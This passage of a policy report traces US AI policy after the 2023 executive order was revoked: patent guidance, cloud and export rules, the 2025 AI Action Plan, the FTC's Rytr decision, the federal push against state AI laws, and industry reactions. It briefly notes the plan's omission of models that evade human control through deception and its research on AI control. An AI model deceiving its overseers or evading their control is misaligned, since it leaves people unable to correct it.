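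The office generally presumes, as it did before, that an application names the right inventors, so Ruth would probably not face questions until a competitor challenged her patent in court. A judge would then apply the statute rather than either version of the guidance. Rich and Borella warned that she might have to show that she conceived every element of the claim herself, and advised inventors to keep their sketches, prompts and records of later changes.

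Squires also dropped the office's worked examples. In one, a professor and an AI expert built a system to generate better versions of a drug, and both counted as inventors of the drug it produced. The example was useful because, as IPKat pointed out, companies may fight over who owns a valuable result when one group builds the AI system and another uses it. The *Pannu* factors still apply between people, but applicants no longer have a current official example of how they apply to someone who built the AI.

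The Patent Office said that the new guidance "implements Executive Order 14179", according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025). Few agencies have publicly linked replacing a particular document to that order. The office did not say whether the president's advisers had identified the old guidance as an obstacle, and Squires's notice gave only legal reasons for withdrawing it.

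The advisers or the office evidently did not object to all of the patent work. The 2023 order had also asked for further patent guidance, possibly on which AI inventions are eligible for a patent, and the office issued an update on eligibility in July 2024. USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* still listed that update as current in April 2026, while the office had moved the 2024 inventorship guidance and its examples to an archive. This suggests that the new director's view of each document mattered more than its origin in Biden's order.

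### The Homeland Security advisory board

The 2023 order directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up a board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. In April 2024, Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas appointed 22 members to the AI Safety and Security Board, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as well as civil-rights leaders and public officials. That November, the department published voluntary recommendations, written with the board's help, on what cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators should do to prevent harm.

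The board lost its members on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the 2023 order, because of a separate memo from the department's acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman. The memo, which was about the misuse of resources, ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. These included the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacking incidents and had nothing to do with the 2023 order.

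The statute that lets the secretary create advisory committees did not require this one, so the department had no duty to appoint new members. The board is not known to have met again. Three of its former members, Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang, signed Trump's voluntary accord in September 2026. The accord deals with companies' own controls, so it is a poor substitute for advice to the people who run power stations.

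### Foreign customers of cloud providers

On 29 January 2024, Commerce proposed the cloud regulations that the 2023 order had called for. American companies that rent out computing power would have had to verify the identity of each foreign customer and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

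Only part of the proposed cloud rule came from Biden's 2023 order. Trump had asked for the identity checks in Executive Order 13984, which he signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Biden's order added the reports on AI training. Both presidents relied on the national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015, which the revocation did not end. The revocation therefore removed the instruction behind the AI reports but left Trump's order on identity checks in place.

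The Commerce Department could still complete the part of its proposed cloud services rule that covers identity checks, but no final rule or formal notice of withdrawal is known. So far, the department's inaction has affected the rule more than the revocation has.

Commerce has approached part of the problem through export controls instead. In May 2025 it warned that Americans may need a license to support training an AI model for a company based in China if they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The department also published warning signs that a buyer might be diverting chips, and told exporters to check new customers and cloud companies carefully.

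These measures are much narrower than the proposal. Suppose a company in Singapore rents thousands of chips from an American provider to train a model for its Chinese parent. Under the proposal, the provider would have had to identify the customer before opening the account, whatever the customer planned to do. Under the 2025 policy, whether the provider needs a license depends on what it knows about how the model will be used. The provider cannot safely ignore obvious signs, but it may never see any if the customer gives a harmless explanation. The identity checks would have cost more and covered many innocent customers, but they would have given investigators a name and address.

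### Why the chip-export rule does not belong on the list

People often count the AI Diffusion Rule among the actions that ended when the 2023 order was revoked. Commerce published the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. It sorted countries into groups and set different limits on how many advanced American AI chips each group could buy. It also put the weights of some very large AI models under export control for the first time.

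The legal authorities cited in the regulation, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces, include the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and several older executive orders, but not the 2023 order. The section 5 review applied only to actions taken under the 2023 order, so on a plain reading it did not cover the regulation.

The Diffusion Rule is easy to mistake for part of the program Trump revoked in January. The same Commerce bureau wrote this rule, the proposed reporting rule and the cloud proposal. The Diffusion Rule also used the 2023 order's threshold of 10^26 training operations, applying it to model weights, and included warnings for cloud providers that help foreign companies train large models. Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler's statement when Commerce dropped the rule could add to the confusion, because he said the administration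 rejected Biden's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies", as quoted in Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*.

Commerce explained its decision on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, arguing that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with other countries. The chipmaker Nvidia, which had opposed the rule from the start, welcomed the decision. Industry opposition probably contributed to the decision, but the administration also wanted friendly countries to build their AI systems on American technology.

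Kessler told enforcement officers not to apply the rule, while Commerce began the process of rescinding it and promised a replacement. The announcement did not complete the repeal, but it relieved companies of the immediate need to comply. They would otherwise have had to start in May 2025, almost four months after Trump revoked the 2023 order.

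## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

When Commerce dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, Trump's advisers were still writing the AI plan he had ordered in January. Executive Order 14179 gave them 180 days, until 22 July. It did not require them to consult anyone outside the government, but the White House invited comments from 6 February to 15 March through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025).

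The law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 comments that month. In April the White House (2025) announced it had published more than 10,000. NITRD, the federal office that helped gather them, lists 10,068.

The White House published the plan on 23 July, a day after the advisers' deadline for submitting it to Trump. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed it. Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), was its main staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. Trump signed three accompanying executive orders, on data-center permits, AI exports and "woke AI" in government. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that those orders, unlike the plan, bind federal agencies.

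The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers regulation, research, worker training, models that anyone can download, and government use of AI. The second, on infrastructure, covers data centers, the electric grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. The third, on diplomacy and security, includes proposals to export American AI to allies, tighten controls on chips, test models for national security risks and screen orders of synthetic DNA.

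### A wider search for rules to remove

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio held the posts that Trump had made responsible for the section 5 review, but they reported no results from it in the plan. They praised him for revoking the 2023 order, which they said had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This criticism is milder than the Republican platform's claim that the order itself hindered innovation. It is also more accurate, because the permanent reporting rule and the cloud rule were still drafts when Trump took office.

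The plan called for a broader review than the one under section 5, which covered only what agencies had done under the 2023 order. OMB was to work with all agencies to find and revise or repeal any regulation, memorandum or guidance document that "unnecessarily" hindered AI. OSTP was to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hindered them.

Suppose a twenty-year-old privacy regulation limits how a hospital can use patient records to train a model. The section 5 review could not cover that regulation, but the new search could. The word "unnecessarily" at least gives officials a reason to consider whether protecting patients is worth the delay, which section 5 did not, but the advisers did not explain how to decide.

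The AI Action Plan also called for a review of every Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation begun under Biden, to make sure none advanced legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The review was to include all the FTC's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, whichever administration they came from. The FTC is an independent agency, and presidents have traditionally not controlled such agencies directly, but as the IAPP noted, Trump has challenged that tradition and claimed the power to fire commissioners at will.

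The AI Action Plan also targeted state AI laws, which neither January order had mentioned. It recommended that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary money for AI, and limit the money if the state's rules might make it less effective. It also recommended that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) examine whether state rules interfered with the commission's work. But it said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation.

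The AI Action Plan did not define a prudent law. Grace Gedye of the nonprofit Consumer Reports told TechTarget that states could not tell which federal funds were at risk. The uncertainty could itself discourage regulation, since legislators may drop a bill if they don't know which grants it might cost their state.

### What the advisers kept or revived

Executive Order 14179 does not contain the word "risk", but the AI Action Plan has a passage on "Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models". The advisers expected dangerous abilities to appear first in American models and soon afterward in those of foreign adversaries.

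Under the 2023 order, developers of the largest models had to give the government the results of their own tests. The plan instead has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, evaluate models in partnership with developers, but does not require them to take part. Both documents address the risks of cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The plan adds explosives but omits models that evade human control through deception, which the 2023 order included.

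The AI Action Plan treated control mainly as a research problem. It proposed a program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military research, to study how to control AI systems, protect them from attack and work out why they behave as they do. According to the plan, engineers often cannot explain a model's output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

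The advisers asked for more on synthetic DNA than Biden had. His framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they screened orders. The advisers wanted a way to enforce screening, and they wanted suppliers to share information about suspicious customers so that a person turned away by one company could not simply try another. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of public records up to 27 August 2026, found neither measure in place. The White House added enforcement after the audit, in the DNA screening policy it issued on 5 November 2026.

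For critical infrastructure, the 2023 order had required yearly assessments of AI risks and an advisory board. The Action Plan restored neither and concentrated on sharing warnings and responding to failures. It recommended that a new center under Homeland Security share information about threats, and that NIST work with industry to include AI in the standards for incident response teams. Federal security officers handling a cyber incident would have to consult their agency's chief AI officer, a post that agencies had created under the 2023 order.

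If an attacker corrupted the data that a water utility's AI system relies on, the plan could help the utility recover faster and warn others. A yearly assessment might have revealed the weakness before the attack.

### The plan as an answer to the January order

Much of the early praise was for the plan's measures to build and spread AI. Box chief executive Aaron Levie called the plan "quite strong" and welcomed its attention to AI's benefits. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, supported its measures on infrastructure, permits and worker training. Both statements come from a White House collection preserved by the American Presidency Project. Because the White House chose the statements, they are a poor guide to general opinion.

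Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil-society groups, gave a more mixed assessment. It saw major progress on innovation and adoption, and credited the plan with preparing for system failures. But it thought the plan did less about other problems, such as models that state falsehoods or lead people to treat them as human.

The plan, which responds to Executive Order 14179, is much more specific about what the government should build than about what it should remove. Trump's January order referred to "barriers" without giving an example. Six months later, in their passage on red tape, his advisers named only one federal document as a barrier to AI, Executive Order 14110, which Trump had already revoked. They mentioned NIST's risk framework elsewhere, but only to recommend removing some of its wording. They asked OMB, OSTP and the public to identify other barriers.

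### What agencies did with it

The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations in the plan. It found that agencies had completed a public output for 7 and partly carried out 54. Another 9 were in progress, and the center could not verify the remaining 33 from public records. Agencies did best where a recommendation required only a document or a program announcement. The center found much less evidence of trained workers, new power supplies or finished data centers, which take longer and also depend on Congress, companies and foreign governments.

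CAISI had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It had also published a preliminary assessment, made with Britain's AI Security Institute, of the cyber abilities of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. CAISI may test American models privately, but these publications do not show what it has learned about them or whether other agencies use its findings.

OSTP issued its request for information on burdensome federal rules in September 2025. There is no known public summary of the replies or list of rules that agencies changed because of them. Also in September, HUD withdrew its guidance on housing advertisements, citing Executive Order 14192, the deregulation order that the advisers had told OMB to use. The withdrawal fits the plan but does not establish that HUD was acting on it.

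The FTC review produced a clearer result on 22 December 2025, when the commission canceled a settlement with Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, called this the commission's first action under the plan. The commission had accused Rytr in 2024 of supplying a tool that customers could use to fake product reviews. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr had settled by agreeing to stop offering any service for writing reviews or testimonials.

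The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argues that the 2024 complaint against Rytr did not describe a violation of the law. It recognizes three situations in which a company may be liable for giving others the means to deceive: the company supplies deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any such use, or even that anyone had published the reviews its product generated. Chairman Andrew Ferguson had written in 2024 that the same theory would make pencil and printer manufacturers liable.

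That comparison is only partly convincing. Unlike a pencil maker, which cannot see what its customers write, Rytr had records showing that some of its customers were producing reviews in bulk, which might have given it reason to suspect fraud. But the commissioners were right that the complaint never made this connection.

The plan probably mattered less to this decision than the change of commissioners. Ferguson had voted against the settlement in December 2024, seven months before the plan came out. The commissioners did not estimate how much the settlement had cost Rytr or anyone else. They reasoned that an order with no violation behind it protects nobody, so any burden it imposes is undue. That reasoning would not justify canceling a well-founded order because it was expensive. The commissioners also promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or deceive customers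 about what their AI can do.

Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, called the plan's emphasis on national security prescient, but wrote that by July 2026 the administration had departed from the plan in responding to vulnerabilities. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic fits that description, because the advisers had proposed partnership with developers and Lutnick instead used export controls.

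### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which went well beyond the plan's advice on states. His advisers had proposed withholding some money from states, but Trump also directed the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued that fifty sets of rules would be especially hard on start-ups and that some states were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models. The table shows the main tasks in the White House text and what officials did about them.

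| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: form the litigation task force | 10 January 2026 | Formed it on 9 January |
| Commerce: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | No published list known |
| Commerce: set conditions on leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Had not done so by 29 September |
| FTC: explain when federal law overrides state laws on AI output | 11 March 2026 | Proposed a statement on 1 July; no final version known |
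| FCC: consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's list | No start date until Commerce publishes the list |
| White House: recommend a law to Congress | None | Issued a framework in March 2026 |

The Commerce Department has not published its list of state laws, which delays more than one of the other tasks. The FCC's 90-day period begins only when Commerce publishes the list, and states lose access to the broadband money only if their laws are on it.

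The money comes from a $42 billion program to extend internet access. According to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026), states were waiting for guidance on how to spend up to $21 billion of it on purposes other than building networks. A state might want to use its share to teach older residents to go online, which the program's statute specifically allows. If Commerce refused because the state also regulates hiring software, the state could argue that Congress never set that condition. Trump's order applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so the state might well win. The delay has also affected states with no AI laws, and senators from both parties have complained.

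The Justice Department has been more active. On 24 April 2026 it joined a suit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law that Trump had singled out in the order. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quoted Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon as saying it was illegal to make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the department's press statement did not mention the new task force, so it is uncertain whether the order influenced the decision.

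In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The plan had called malicious deepfakes a risk and praised a federal law against sexual deepfakes. On 4 September a judge refused to block the Minnesota law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company appealed the ruling.

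In its proposal, the FTC made a more unusual argument, warning that companies that "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with state law may be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Colorado's law was again the main example, although the state had already repealed it, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

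The argument works best for questions with a definite answer. A state that required a chatbot to give a false crime statistic would mislead users. But much of the software that discrimination laws cover makes predictions. Two programs that score rental applicants may be equally accurate overall and still reject different numbers of people from each racial group. A landlord who chooses the program with the smaller racial gap has not told anyone anything false. The commission's concern would be justified if a state made the landlord use a less accurate program and the vendor hid this from customers.

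The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the commission to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, wrote that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compared the proposal with the commission's 1978 attempt to limit advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers. Even a final policy statement would be guidance, and a court would have to agree with the commission's reading of the statute before a state law could be overridden.

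Congress could override state laws more securely. In March 2026 the administration asked it for a national standard that would replace some state AI laws but leave states their powers over child protection, zoning and their own purchases of AI. In June a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If Congress passed it, some disclosure duties would be statutory, and a later president could not revoke them by executive order.

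## How the technology industry reacted

Trade groups praised the repeal of the 2023 order within days, while the large developers the order covered said almost nothing. Technology companies agreed much more on the need for a federal law to override state AI rules, which they had been requesting since early 2025, more than a year before the House draft.

### The first week

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, according to Quartz, welcomed the repeal without reservation. Its president, Steve DelBianco, praised Trump for "repealing Biden's restrictive rules on energy production and AI development". NetChoice also called the 2023 order a "red tape wishlist" in the same statement. "Wishlist" is more accurate than "restrictive rules", because most of what Biden wanted from private companies was still only planned when Trump revoked the order. The group did not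 name a provision that had harmed any of its members.

The Washington Times (2025) quoted similar praise from Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency. He attributed the order to "AI doomers & decels" (people who fear an AI catastrophe or want to slow its development) and argued that solving AI's current problems required faster innovation.

Some venture investors had wanted the repeal for months. Marc Andreessen, who sits on Meta's board, had warned in summer 2024 against "onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025). David Sacks, another investor, had joined the administration by January. He presented the replacement order in the Oval Office as a policy to make America "the world capital in artificial intelligence", Axios (2025) reported.

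Software companies were more measured. On 23 January, the Business Software Alliance applauded the replacement order's aims and asked for "clear, consistent rules and direction at the national level", without mentioning the 2023 order (BSA, 2025). In March, it asked the White House to expand the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data (BSA, 2025). The alliance did not describe the project as Biden's work, although he had used the 2023 order to start its pilot.

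Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI company Scale, told reporters that Executive Order 14110 "had a lot in it" and that his company strongly agreed with some parts. Wang, who was in Washington for the inauguration, hoped for fewer restrictions under Trump but declined to name anything harmful in the order.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta are not known to have praised or criticized the repeal that week. Some still had public contact with the new president. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai sat on the dais at the inauguration, and the next day Trump promoted Stargate, a data-center venture involving OpenAI. The companies may have been content to let NetChoice speak for them, or seen little to gain from discussing an order whose goals several of them had publicly supported under Biden.

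The law firm Mintz (2025) gave another possible reason for the muted response. It called the repeal partly symbolic, because agencies had already produced more than 60 studies and other documents under the order.

Axios noted that industry had been asking the government to focus on specific risks and to assess how existing laws apply to AI. The EEOC, the Labor Department and HUD had explained how existing laws apply in their guidance on hiring, wages and housing. When the agencies withdrew much of that guidance, companies lost legal explanations of the kind the industry had requested.

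### What the companies asked for in March

The White House asked for comments on its AI plan by 15 March 2025, and the largest developers were more specific in their submissions than before. The table compares three of these submissions.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Voluntary, with secure test sites at federal agencies | Government builds its own capacity; testing becomes compulsory if evidence shows critical security risks | Voluntary evaluations led by Commerce and NIST |
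| AI Safety Institute | Perhaps "reimagine" it as a single point of contact | Keep it and build on its agreements with companies | Not mentioned |
| Standards | Government coordinates standards for evaluating and protecting advanced models | NIST writes security standards for computing clusters and model weights | Government supports industry protocols and recognized international standards |
| Reporting | Companies share information voluntarily, with strong protections for it | Government encourages companies to disclose more, toward a common standard | Companies keep publishing technical summaries; no duty to reveal trade secrets |
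| State laws | Override those on the security of advanced models, for participating companies | No request | Override those that affect advanced models |

OpenAI, through its vice president for global affairs (Lehane, 2025), proposed that developers give the government access to their models and knowledge of AI risks in exchange for classified warnings about threats, an easier route to government contracts and relief from state laws. Lehane counted 781 state AI bills introduced that year and cited California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed in 2024, as an example of what the federal government should override.

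Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out that OpenAI and most of its main rivals had already agreed to voluntary testing under Biden, so the new terms of the bargain were mostly benefits for the companies. Meyer also thought OpenAI wanted to avoid federal legislation. But Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override the state laws, so a purely voluntary arrangement with the Commerce Department could not have provided the relief he wanted.

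Lehane also wanted Trump to use the Defense Production Act to give data centers priority for gas turbines and transformers. Critics of the 2023 order had objected to Biden's use of the same law to demand reports from AI developers. OpenAI's request was closer to the law's traditional purpose because it concerned the supply of equipment, but it also called for government intervention in the market.

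Anthropic (2025) asked to keep the most from Biden's program. It wanted the White House to preserve the AI Safety Institute, have NIST develop national security tests, and use Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security to speed up government purchases. It cited its own finding that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, which it checked in exercises with the American and British institutes. It also found that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user made a malicious purpose clear.

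Anthropic asked the Trump administration to "encourage" companies to share how they developed, tested and secured their models, but did not ask it to restore the 2023 order's reporting duty. Its proposal made compulsory testing depend on evidence that the government still had to gather. The request was cautious given that Anthropic expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or 2027.

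In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google criticized policymakers for having paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and overlooked the harm misguided regulation can do. In a public summary, Google called for a federal framework to replace "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules" on developing the most advanced models.

Google wanted to keep several Biden-era AI policies. It recommended preserving the limits on national security uses of AI and the minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. It also cited M-24-18, the Biden administration's memorandum on buying AI, to support making systems from different suppliers work together. But it asked agencies not to impose special purchasing requirements "just because a system includes AI components", and much of M-24-18 consisted of such requirements.

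Google's most distinctive idea was "home government" testing. An American developer would work with the American government on a narrow set of security tests, and other countries would accept the results. If France wanted to know whether a Google model could help someone build a chemical weapon, it would rely on the American assessment instead of running its own. This would spare developers repeated tests, but other governments would have to trust an agency whose budget and priorities they do not control.

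By 17 March, Microsoft had published only a blog post by its president, Brad Smith, on the AI Diffusion Rule, and Meta had not publicized its submission. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* later covered both companies in a survey of the filings and found widespread support for consistent rules instead of differing state laws. IBM also asked the White House to override state laws, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), and Just Security listed the Business Roundtable among the supporters of such an override.

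Microsoft later took a clearer position on testing when it agreed to work with CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quotes Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, as saying that testing for national security risks "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments". She reasoned that governments have security expertise that companies lack. This is a good argument for government involvement, but not necessarily for compulsory tests.

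### Why they differed

Google opposed broad disclosure, arguing that it could help competitors copy products and show attackers how to get around safeguards. It also argued that developers should not be liable for customers' misuse, since they often cannot see how a customer uses a model. OpenAI objected to state laws partly on the grounds that states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones.

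Those reasons fit the companies' commercial interests, but how far those interests shaped their positions can only be inferred. Compliance costs probably explain the wish for one national rule better than they explain the differences between these companies, because all five could afford the paperwork. A smaller developer might find it much harder to follow different rules in several states.

Market position seems to explain more of the companies' views, especially on chip exports. All four companies whose views were public by mid-March wanted changes to the Diffusion Rule's limits on chip sales abroad. Google, which rents out computing power around the world, complained of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Microsoft, another large cloud provider, and OpenAI wanted more countries exempted from the limits. OpenAI described its potential customers as nearly the whole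 world outside China and its few allies. Anthropic, which had no comparable cloud business, wanted tighter limits. Under the rule, a buyer in most countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips without a license, and Anthropic feared that smugglers would exploit this.

In its advice on government purchasing, Google complained about "legacy vendors" and "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices". It named no company, but it has often made similar complaints about Microsoft, which supplies much of the government's office software. Agencies that followed the advice would find it easier to switch to Google.

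The difference between open and closed models probably mattered most to Meta, which at the time let people download the weights of its main models. Meta could not recall downloaded copies, whereas a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can add a safeguard after release. Tests required before release, or liability for what users did later, would therefore have been riskier for Meta. OpenAI kept its leading models closed, and its proposed restrictions on Chinese models would also have hurt a free competitor. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that both OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek's rise to justify policies they had already lobbied for.

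OpenAI expressed interest in government contracts. Lehane complained that security approval for AI tools took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector, and he asked the government to pay for models trained on classified data. Google and Anthropic also wanted faster purchasing. Companies that hope to sell to an administration have a reason not to criticize its first decisions. This may help explain why the three companies were silent in January, but none has said so.

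### Whether the 2023 order had burdened companies

Before 2025, the main thing Executive Order 14110 directly required of AI developers was to answer a compulsory Commerce Department survey in January 2024. News accounts of the repeal described a continuing duty to share safety-test results, but the department had never finished the rule that would have required regular reports. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that little is publicly known about how the confidential exchanges worked.

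Executive Order 14110 required reports on tests that the largest companies had reason to run anyway, since several had welcomed outside oversight in earlier commitments to Biden. Companies selling AI to the government faced more detailed requirements through contracts, but the first of those requirements took effect only in December 2024.

No published estimate covers the whole cost of the order to industry. The nearest figure is Commerce's estimate for the proposed reporting rule, about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. If an hour of a lawyer's or engineer's time costs $150, each company would spend:

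333 × $150 = about $50,000 a year

Anthropic's submission put the price of 1,700 H100 chips at about $40 million, or roughly $23,500 each. At that price, the 100,000 chips needed to reach the rule's threshold for computing clusters would cost about $2.35 billion. By Commerce's estimate, a company buying that many would spend $1 on reporting for every $47,000 it spent on chips. Even if Commerce had underestimated the work a hundredfold, the reports would cost about 0.2% as much as the chips.

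The order could also have imposed costs that an estimate of paperwork hours would not include. A developer might have feared that hackers would steal its answers from government systems, or that the Commerce Department would use them to write stricter rules. Investors could have held back money because of that uncertainty. The critics argued plausibly that the order might become expensive, but they offered little evidence that it already was.

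No known study isolates the effect of the repeal on investment. On 21 January 2025, one day after the revocation, Stargate's partners announced plans to invest up to $500 billion. They must have begun planning while the 2023 order was still in force, so the announcement is poor evidence that the order was deterring investment. The announcement also did not prove that new spending would follow. Elon Musk claimed that the partners did not have the money, and Trump replied only that "they're very rich people, so I hope they do".

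Any later rise in investment would be hard to attribute to the repeal, because Trump also changed energy policy, dropped the Diffusion Rule and promoted data centers. Google called a possible shortage of new energy "the core constraint to expanding AI infrastructure in the near term". Anthropic wanted 50 more gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, and OpenAI complained that transmission lines can take ten years or more to complete. None of the three asked Commerce to withdraw the proposed reporting rule, although it was still on the government's agenda. Companies usually mention the rules that worry them, so the rule may not have been a major concern, though they may also have assumed it had been abandoned.

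### The calls for binding rules in 2026

Soon after the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed its support for safety testing and data centers but called strict export controls and "AI development transparency standards" crucial next steps.

Most trade groups still preferred voluntary arrangements. When Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the order's voluntary system for evaluating advanced models and its protections for confidential information (CCIA, 2026). TechNet, a network of technology executives, praised the order's collaborative approach.

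NetChoice recalled celebrating the end of the 2023 order and trusted Trump to apply his new order lightly. But its policy director, Patrick Hedger, feared that the system "will not remain voluntary" under a later president. His worry was reasonable, since another president could rewrite the order. Hedger wanted Congress to pass a national framework.

By July 2026, some people in the leading laboratories were worried about the technology itself. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the government to back an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Later that month, several company leaders signed Trump's voluntary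 accord, which gave the government no power to slow development.

Amodei set out what he wanted from Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Companies developing the most advanced models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block a dangerous training run. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause in AI development.

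Amodei's proposal would go much further than the 2023 order, which relied on developers' own tests and gave the government no power to stop a training run. It also went well beyond Anthropic's 2025 submission, which had asked the government to gather evidence before deciding whether to require even testing. OpenAI had wanted a "purely voluntary" partnership in March 2025, but eighteen months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a slower pace. But by supporting the September call, Altman and the others did not commit themselves to every part of Amodei's November plan.

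Sacks, who was advising Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Ted Cruz had made the same charge in 2024. The charge has some merit here. Anthropic can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a smaller company trying to catch up, and a waiting period for everyone could help the leaders keep their positions. The rules would probably not cover a start-up that builds products on someone else's model, since Amodei aimed them at companies developing the most advanced models.

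But the plan would also restrict Anthropic. The government could block its training runs, and the waiting period would delay its own use of its strongest models. Anthropic had suggested compulsory testing as early as March 2025, but only if evidence of serious risk emerged. It may also have had a more practical motive. In June 2026, Commerce had used a letter based on a disputed reading of export law to force it to disable two models, so Anthropic might prefer rules it could read in advance, even if they were strict.

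A company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. For example, DNA suppliers who wanted compulsory screening might profit from it. Sacks's objection is a good reason to check how large a developer must be for Amodei's rules to apply and who would choose the outside testers. But it does not rebut Amodei's claim that the most advanced models are too dangerous to leave to voluntary promises.

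## How civil-rights, labor and consumer groups reacted

### The first statements

Civil-rights, labor and consumer groups mostly opposed the repeal of the 2023 order, but some were also opposing other orders that week. On 23 January 2025, Maya Wiley, head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, condemned Trump's attack on "core equal opportunity executive orders" in *Trump Executive Order Attempts to Reverse Civil Rights and Drive Division*. The statement was about diversity and equal opportunity, and the coalition of national organizations is not known to have commented on the AI repeal that month.

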